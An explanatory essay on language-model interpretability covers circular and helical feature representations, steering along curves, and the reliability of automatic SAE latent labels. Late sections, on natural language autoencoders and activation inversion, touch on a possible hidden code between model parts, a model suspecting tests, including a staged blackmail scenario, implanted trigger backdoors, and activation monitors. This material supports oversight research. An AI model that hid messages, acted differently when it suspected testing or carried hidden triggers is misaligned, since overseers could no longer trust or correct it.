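In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles like this in real models. They looked for irreducible features, to exclude planes that merely combine simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

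The researchers searched using SAEs. An SAE with only two latents for a circle would have to activate both at most points. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many latents with similar directions instead. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 Small. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. Few other groups were interpretable, and the researchers don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

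Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, about as many as it would get by guessing, so a model can represent the weekdays in a circle without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, the researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's position on it and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted for the purpose.

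### A circle that does not do the sum

The interventions show that the models can take the starting day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They tested this by patching between the two kinds of problem. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February", and such patches gave the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Patching from a month question into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

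The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Just 28 neurons do most of the combining at that layer 18 step, and ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

### Numbers on a spiral

The numbers in these sums don't lie along a single direction either. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix C multiplied by nine quantities:

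[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first quantity places the number on a line, and the others place it on four circles. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral, and the paper calls the full combination a generalized helix. The numbers 23 and 33 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but differ on the line and on the circle with the longest period. The numbers 23 and 24 are close on the line but opposite each other on the circle with period 2, which separates odd from even.

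To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers took prompts with the wrong first number and patched in different approximations of the right number's activation. They measured how much each patch raised the score of the right answer:

| Patch | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 8.34 |
| Spiral | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Main directions of variation | 6.13 |
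| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The line adds little to the circles. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the number of adjustable parameters alone doesn't explain the result. But the main directions of variation did better than the spiral on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the spiral probably isn't the whole representation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by combining the angles of the two numbers, like turning the hand of a clock. They identified the layers that build the spiral for the answer, but could not isolate the rotation. Lee and colleagues list the spiral as a last-layer result, although Kantamneni and Tegmark also show it in the output of GPT-J's first layer.

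### Concentric codes

A circular representation can still meet both of Olah's conditions for linearity. The code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks fails the second condition, because a vector's length encodes a token's position in a sequence instead of the strength of a feature.

The networks had to memorise and repeat up to nine tokens. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and each vector is multiplied by 1 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. The sequence A, B, B then adds up to (1, 0.11). To decode it, the network outputs the dominant token, A, and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0, 0.11), so it outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). The remaining (0, 0.01) gives the final B. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

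A linear probe can read the first token but not the third. Across the eight possible sequences, the second number takes these values:

| Third token | Values of the second number |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.10, 1.00, 1.10 |
| B | 0.01, 0.11, 1.01, 1.11 |

The values for A and B alternate, so no threshold separates them. The first number doesn't help, because it always equals 1.11 minus the second.

In networks with 64 hidden units, replacing a token by adding a suitably scaled vector worked 87% of the time. Interventions based on a separate subspace for each position never worked, and those based on one for each pair of neighbouring tokens worked 1% of the time. A nonlinear MLP probe also failed when it read the whole sequence at once. Probes succeeded only if they removed the tokens one by one. This makes the concentric code a stronger counterexample than the circle, where a linear probe can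 identify every day of the week.

Networks with at least 512 units had a separate subspace for each position. Changing a token by magnitude also worked in those networks, so the evidence for a concentric code in smaller networks is mainly that the linear methods failed there. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this.

### Steering along a curve

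If the values of a concept form a curve, a straight steering path can leave the curve. In the example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle, where no day lies. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of this kind a representation manifold, and several have tried steering along one.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers treat these predictions as the model's belief about the distribution's mean and spread (standard deviation).

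As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the average activations traced a curve. Varying the spread produced a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Linear probes could identify the mean with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for means close to them.

The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Adding part of the difference of means moved the mean prediction to 500 but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along a curve through the average activations changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100. An independent reproduction found the same curves and the same advantage for curved steering, but could not match the paper's figures for estimating one probe from its neighbours, even with the original code.

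A wide spread can occur naturally. When the mean of the numbers in a list changed from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's unsteered predictions became more spread out before settling on the new distribution. Steering along a straight line is still a poor way to change only the mean.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved steering on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering, where lower is better:

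| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday on the curved path from Monday to Thursday, but on straight paths it often jumped between values that are not neighbours. The team also searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly, and the paths it found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

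Both methods reach the same endpoint, so the advantage applies only to the values in between. The curve is also built to pass through the average activation for every intermediate day, so it uses information that the straight line doesn't. A path made of short straight steps from each day to the next would be a fairer comparison, because it would pass through the same points.

### Is the weekday circle continuous?

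Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that whether steering produces smooth changes between weekdays depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered along the curve at layer 2, the outputs changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing rapidly in between.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would produce activations between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which they took as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused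 shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved closer to the centre as the uncertainty grew. In ordinary web text, the preceding words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers removed this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

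These results weaken the weekday circle as a counterexample to the idea that each concept has a single direction. Each day could be a feature with its own direction, and the distance from the centre could give its strength. Like the five features in the pentagon example, these seven can share a plane because they rarely occur together. Their calendar order would still need an explanation, but it would not require a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are naturally discrete and that a concept such as colour might behave differently.

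### An exception to the hypothesis or an extension of it

Engels and colleagues propose replacing single directions with small subspaces. In their version, an activation is still a sum:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f is now a short list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a point on a circle, instead of a single strength. Each matrix V maps its list into a small subspace that is nearly at right angles to the other subspaces. If every list has only one number, this is the original hypothesis.

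The strong form is false if it means that every feature is a single direction. The spiral is better evidence of this than the weekdays, because numbers left out when fitting the spiral still fall in their expected places on it. Giving each of the 100 numbers its own direction would not explain that. Smith's looser wording could still be right, because researchers have found only a few clear exceptions.

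For most of these cases, extending the hypothesis to include subspaces with a few dimensions seems more accurate than abandoning it. Probes and patches still work on circles and spirals when researchers let them use more than one dimension. But researchers need to limit the size of the subspaces before the experiment. Otherwise no result could refute the extended hypothesis, because the whole activation space counts as a subspace of itself.

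With such a limit, two kinds of result would count against the extended version. The first is a feature that a model uses but no small subspace contains. To show this, researchers would have to search for a subspace using many examples, then find that patching it fails on new examples while a nonlinear intervention succeeds. The concentric code meets this standard in small recurrent networks, but none of these studies found such a code in a large language model.

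The other is a pair of features whose contributions don't add. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for each combination of mean and spread by adding the contributions from their two separate curves, but this failed. In the reproduction, the errors were largest when both values were far from those used to fit the curves. Mean and spread could plausibly be a single feature with two parameters, since both describe one distribution. But if researchers merged features every time addition failed, no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

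## Checking that a direction means what its label says

Researchers have to put into words what a direction or small subspace represents. An SAE can have a million latents, too many for people to label by hand, so language models now write most of the labels and grade them as well.

### How automatic labelling works

The usual method comes from the 2023 OpenAI project on describing neurons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used a typical version on the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B:

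1. For each latent, they collected 20 passages that activate it, five from each of four levels of activation strength. Other researchers often take mainly the strongest ones.
2. A language model called the explainer read the passages and described what they had in common. Kim and colleagues collected descriptions from three different explainers.
3. A language model called the scorer received the description and a mixture of passages, and predicted which ones activate the latent.

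The detection score is the accuracy of these predictions. For the second score, fuzzing, the scorer is given activating passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

Suppose a latent responds to the word "court" and its label is "legal writing". The scorer can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the latent, so the detection score is high. The fuzzing score is low because the label fits every word in those passages equally well.

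Nobody knows the correct label for a latent, so there is nothing to check a proposed label against. The experiments with random networks and frozen SAEs also showed that a latent can score well without matching anything the model has learned.

The label can also depend on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early transformer. The sentences seemed to share a simple pattern, but the top sentences from another dataset could share a different one. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing labels on several datasets, partly because any one dataset contains only a narrow range of the sentences people could write.

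### Three ways for a label to be wrong

A label is too broad if it covers text that doesn't activate the direction. The latent for words starting with S, for example, stayed inactive on "short". To detect this error, researchers need to collect new text that fits the label and measure how often the direction activates on it, which is the direction's sensitivity.

A label is too narrow if the direction also activates on text that the label doesn't cover. The test is to show a judge activating passages that the explainer never saw and count how many the judge says fit the label.

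A label can also fit the examples that activate a direction most strongly but fail on the rest, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent and the Titanic neuron. Scoring the label separately at each level of activation strength reveals this failure, which an average over all levels can hide and a test on only the strongest examples will miss.

The detection score is much better at revealing labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. Suppose a latent responds to all European capitals but has the label "Paris". In a test with ten activating passages and ten random ones, perhaps four of the activating passages mention Paris. The scorer accepts those four and rejects the ten random passages, so it gets 14 of 20 right, or 70%.

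Suppose the latent responds only to Paris but has the label "European capitals". The scorer accepts all ten activating passages. It rejects the random passages, which seldom mention any capital, and so scores close to 100%, even though the label is wrong for every European capital except Paris. Passages about Rome and Madrid would expose the error, but a random sample will rarely include them.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites separate papers reporting that automatic labels can be too broad, fail to distinguish one latent from another, or leave out a latent's effect on the model's output.

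### Testing whether a latent responds to similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it.

The researchers left automatic labels out of the request because, in early tests, including one made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. They think this is because the labels were sometimes too general.

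Most latents did well in a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. But of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Chance may explain some of the 82, but it can't plausibly explain the 23. With only ten passages, a latent that responds to 80% of similar text would still activate on five or fewer about 3% of the time.

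The new passages might have been bad imitations, so people rated a sample without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that really were examples.

Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 of 1,347 is only 6%. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left out 79% of the latents they had sampled. Some activated too rarely to provide enough examples, and others stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Rare latents are often the ones a safety monitor would need. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, so the labels in a larger dictionary are more specific but tend to be less reliable.

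High sensitivity doesn't show that a label is right, because the latent may respond to many other things as well.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

Even a small rate of false alarms can make a detector useless if the concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present at 1 token in 1,000, and a latent activates on 95% of those tokens and on 5% of all others. In 100,000 tokens, this gives:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
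|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 95 | 5 |
| Concept absent | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The concept is present at only 95 of the 5,090 tokens where the latent is active, so the label is right for about 2% of them.

The same latent would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, because it would be right 95% of the time, both overall and when active. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

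The rate of false alarms would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for the label to be right even half the time. Raising the threshold for counting the latent as active helps, because labels usually fit strong activations better, but it also misses more real cases. To test a threshold, researchers have to measure false alarms on a large sample of ordinary text in which the concept is as rare as it will be in use.

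### Where the labelling process goes wrong

A low score doesn't show whether the explainer wrote a bad description or the latent has no consistent meaning. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for telling these cases apart. It shows the passages that activate a latent alongside the three descriptions and their scores, and the user assigns the latent to one of five categories. A classifier learns from these decisions and sorts the remaining latents.

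Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours. These are the resulting totals:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Description misses a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Description misses the topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
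| Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so rewriting the descriptions would not fix them. The experts agreed, but the totals are weak evidence because each expert assigned only 85 to 106 latents to a final category by hand, and the classifier assigned the rest.

One of the paper's authors later prepared reference answers for 233 latents with the help of a language model. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement with these answers, averaged over the five categories, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts found no coherent pattern in 18 to 24% of the latents they categorised by hand, while the figure in the totals was 43 to 46%. Neither range is a good estimate for the whole SAE, because DECODE favours ambiguous latents when selecting which ones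 to show.

The category may also include latents that have a consistent role. A latent could resemble the "John" neuron, which always had the same output although its inputs had little in common. Someone who saw only the passages that activate such a latent would probably call it noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these latents may need their own category.

The study gives better evidence about the automatic scores. The experts correctly identified 67 to 87% of the latents without a coherent pattern. A rule that used scores and similar statistics instead of human judgement identified only 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained. A stricter rule might have done better, since this one accepted average scores above 0.35, even though guessing should give 0.5.

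The experts found some errors only by comparing two latents. For example, one latent activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different latent. Each latent's description was reasonable on its own.

The human judgements also had problems. One expert, who read the descriptions before the passages, rejected "missing" as the meaning of a latent because few passages seemed to match. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem.

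### From matching directions to intervening on them

The labelling scores use only text. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) ranks four checks that also use the direction itself or the effects of changing it. All four test whether a particular latent matches a concept the researcher already has in mind.

The simplest check is the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and a direction already known to represent the concept, such as a difference of means. The second is the share of texts containing the concept on which the latent activates. The other two checks intervene on the latent. Ablation specificity is how much removing the latent affects the intended concept, divided by how much it affects other concepts on average. Steering specificity is the same ratio for adding the latent. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention affected the intended concept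 about as much as it affected other concepts on average.

Bal tested these checks on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, so the correct directions were known. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder, every feature had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The median ablation specificity was 134, so most of the matches were real. But two of the 22 latents, both with cosines above 0.999, never activated when their feature was present.

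The cause was a pair of features pointing in opposite directions, like those in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0), feature B has direction (−1, 0), and the SAE has one latent with direction (1, 0). When A is present, the latent's value before the ReLU is 1, so it activates. When B is present, the value is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The cosine between the latent and B is −1. Researchers usually ignore the sign, so this counts as a perfect match. Ablating the latent when B is present does nothing, because the latent is already at 0. But setting it to −1 adds (−1, 0) to the activation, which is B's direction. The latent is therefore useless for detecting B but works well for steering towards it. In Bal's network, one such latent had an ablation effect of zero and a steering specificity of 310.

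In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features (77%) had latents that never activated, but only one of those 17 had passed the cosine test. The abstract mistakenly says that up to 77% of the features that passed had such latents. When Bal trained the SAEs again, 18 features passed in the bad one, and three of those had inactive latents. The first bad SAE had matched only about a tenth of the features to the same standard, so these rates vary a lot between training runs.

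The next table gives the four checks in Bal's order:

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a known direction | The latent points the right way | Whether it ever activates |
| Activation when the concept is present | The latent responds to the concept | Whether it responds to other things too |
| Ablation specificity | Removing the latent affects this concept more than others | What adding it does, and whether the result holds for other kinds of text |
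| Steering specificity | Adding the latent affects this concept more than others | Whether it activates when the concept is present |

Bal presents the list as running from weaker to stronger causal evidence, but steering doesn't replace the earlier checks. In the example of opposite features, the latent passed the steering test for B but failed two of the earlier tests. Monitoring a concept requires the activation and ablation results, and controlling the model requires the steering result.

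These checks also depend on which other concepts the researcher includes. A latent for all European capitals could have high specificity for "Paris" if the only other concepts in the test were chess and gardening.

Results on a real model were less clear. Bal found directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 Small, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without, and compared them with the latents of an SAE. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never activated on its concept. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so ablation may have affected the intended concepts no more than the others. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either the SAE lacks separate latents for these subjects, or eight prompts are too few to find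 a good direction for each.

### Describing activations in sentences

Some newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly in words. Meng and colleagues insert a latent's decoder direction into a model's activations and train the model to write the latent's existing label. The trained model can then label latents it hasn't seen, without passages that activate them. On a carefully filtered test set, 56% of its labels agreed with existing labels in the best configuration and about 4% in the worst. The existing labels come from the usual procedure, so the model may also learn their errors. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct.

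Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labels in the main part of training. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but it compresses each activation into a few paragraphs of text instead of a sparse list of numbers. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

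‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction of the activation. This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also added a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the verbalizer's writing from changing too much. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations.

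The two parts could in principle share a private code, in which ordinary-looking descriptions carry hidden information in their wording. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Statements in a description can still be false. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

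Researchers can check what an NLA description claims about the text by reading the text. The method is attractive because it also produces claims about what the model is planning or believes, but these are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them using other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that, well before answering, it took the user for a Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

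They also made steering vectors by editing descriptions. In a system prompt, they told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, and it answered with even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. They then took the description at one token of the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

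The edit didn't mention which number to write, so the vector probably affected something the model uses to choose its answer. This is good evidence that the reconstructor can build useful directions from words. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because the reconstructor will turn any text into a vector, even if the text is false.

NLAs can also miss what a model is thinking about. The researchers used them to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, examining 50 random tokens from each transcript. On seven sets of test questions, the NLA descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, even though the model never wrote that it suspected anything. But in the staged blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. Random sampling would miss many of these written remarks, but the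 descriptions showed no suspicion even at tokens right next to them.

Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the NLA flagged two, both from conversations about designing tests. Even with this low false alarm rate of 4%, nearly all flagged transcripts would be false alarms if only 1 transcript in 1,000 involved real suspicion.

### Writing text that activates a direction

Instead of describing a direction, a model can write examples of text that activates it. Researchers can then run the original model on the examples and see whether they work. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model of this kind from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. For a direction v and a generated text x, the reward is

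s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, hₜ) at any token t

where hₜ is the original model's activation at token t. The original model itself provides the score, so training needs no human labels and no language model as a judge.

When the researchers gave the text generator directions from an SAE it hadn't trained on, at least one of eight generated texts activated the latent 89% of the time. For about 30% of latents, the best text activated the latent more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 million tokens. The generated texts also read about as naturally as ordinary writing.

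The tool could identify steering vectors as well. A language model saw eight texts for each of 334 AxBench concepts and had to pick the right concept from a list of ten:

| Source of the eight texts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Real texts about the concept | 99.4% |
| Generated to activate the vector | 95.8% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% |
| J-lens tokens, summarised in prose | 85.3% |
| Strongest activations in a 10-million-token sample | 61.4% |

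The low score for the last method gives reason to doubt the usual labelling procedure, which starts from passages of that kind. But choosing from ten concepts is much easier than writing an accurate label, because the right answer is on the list and the others may be unrelated to it.

A harder test used directions whose meaning the researchers had built in. They added small sets of weights to the model, each with one direction that detects a trigger and another that makes the model write a chosen set of words. For example, the code 864 would make it write "sleeping beauty". When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts generated from the detecting direction named the theme. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none named the code, although the added weights responded to 95% of prompts with the right code and only 0.1% of prompts with other codes. A direction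 can therefore detect something precisely even when the best available tool fails to identify it.

The 69% is also inflated, because the researchers tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result, which requires knowing the answer. With both signs pooled, the figure was 35%.

Running the original model confirms that a generated text activates the direction, but doesn't show what else activates it. The reward that makes the texts reliable also favours the strongest activations, where a label is most likely to look better than it is. The texts for one direction also tend to resemble each other. When a language model wrote labels from them, a judge using those labels recognised only 38% of the real passages that activate the direction, compared with 71% for labels based on real passages, so the generated texts led to narrow labels. Choosing a more varied set of generated texts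 didn't close the gap.

For 6.5% of the latents, none of the 64 generated texts worked. Failures were far more common for latents that respond to lists and tables (29%) than for those that respond to topics (0.1%). De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a latent activates. If so, models that describe directions should also do poorly on the same latents.

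### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Anthropic has begun to build monitors for its deployed models on methods that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. He also explains why the team now puts safety work with results expected within 18 months ahead of its older goal of fully explaining neural networks. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what it is doing.
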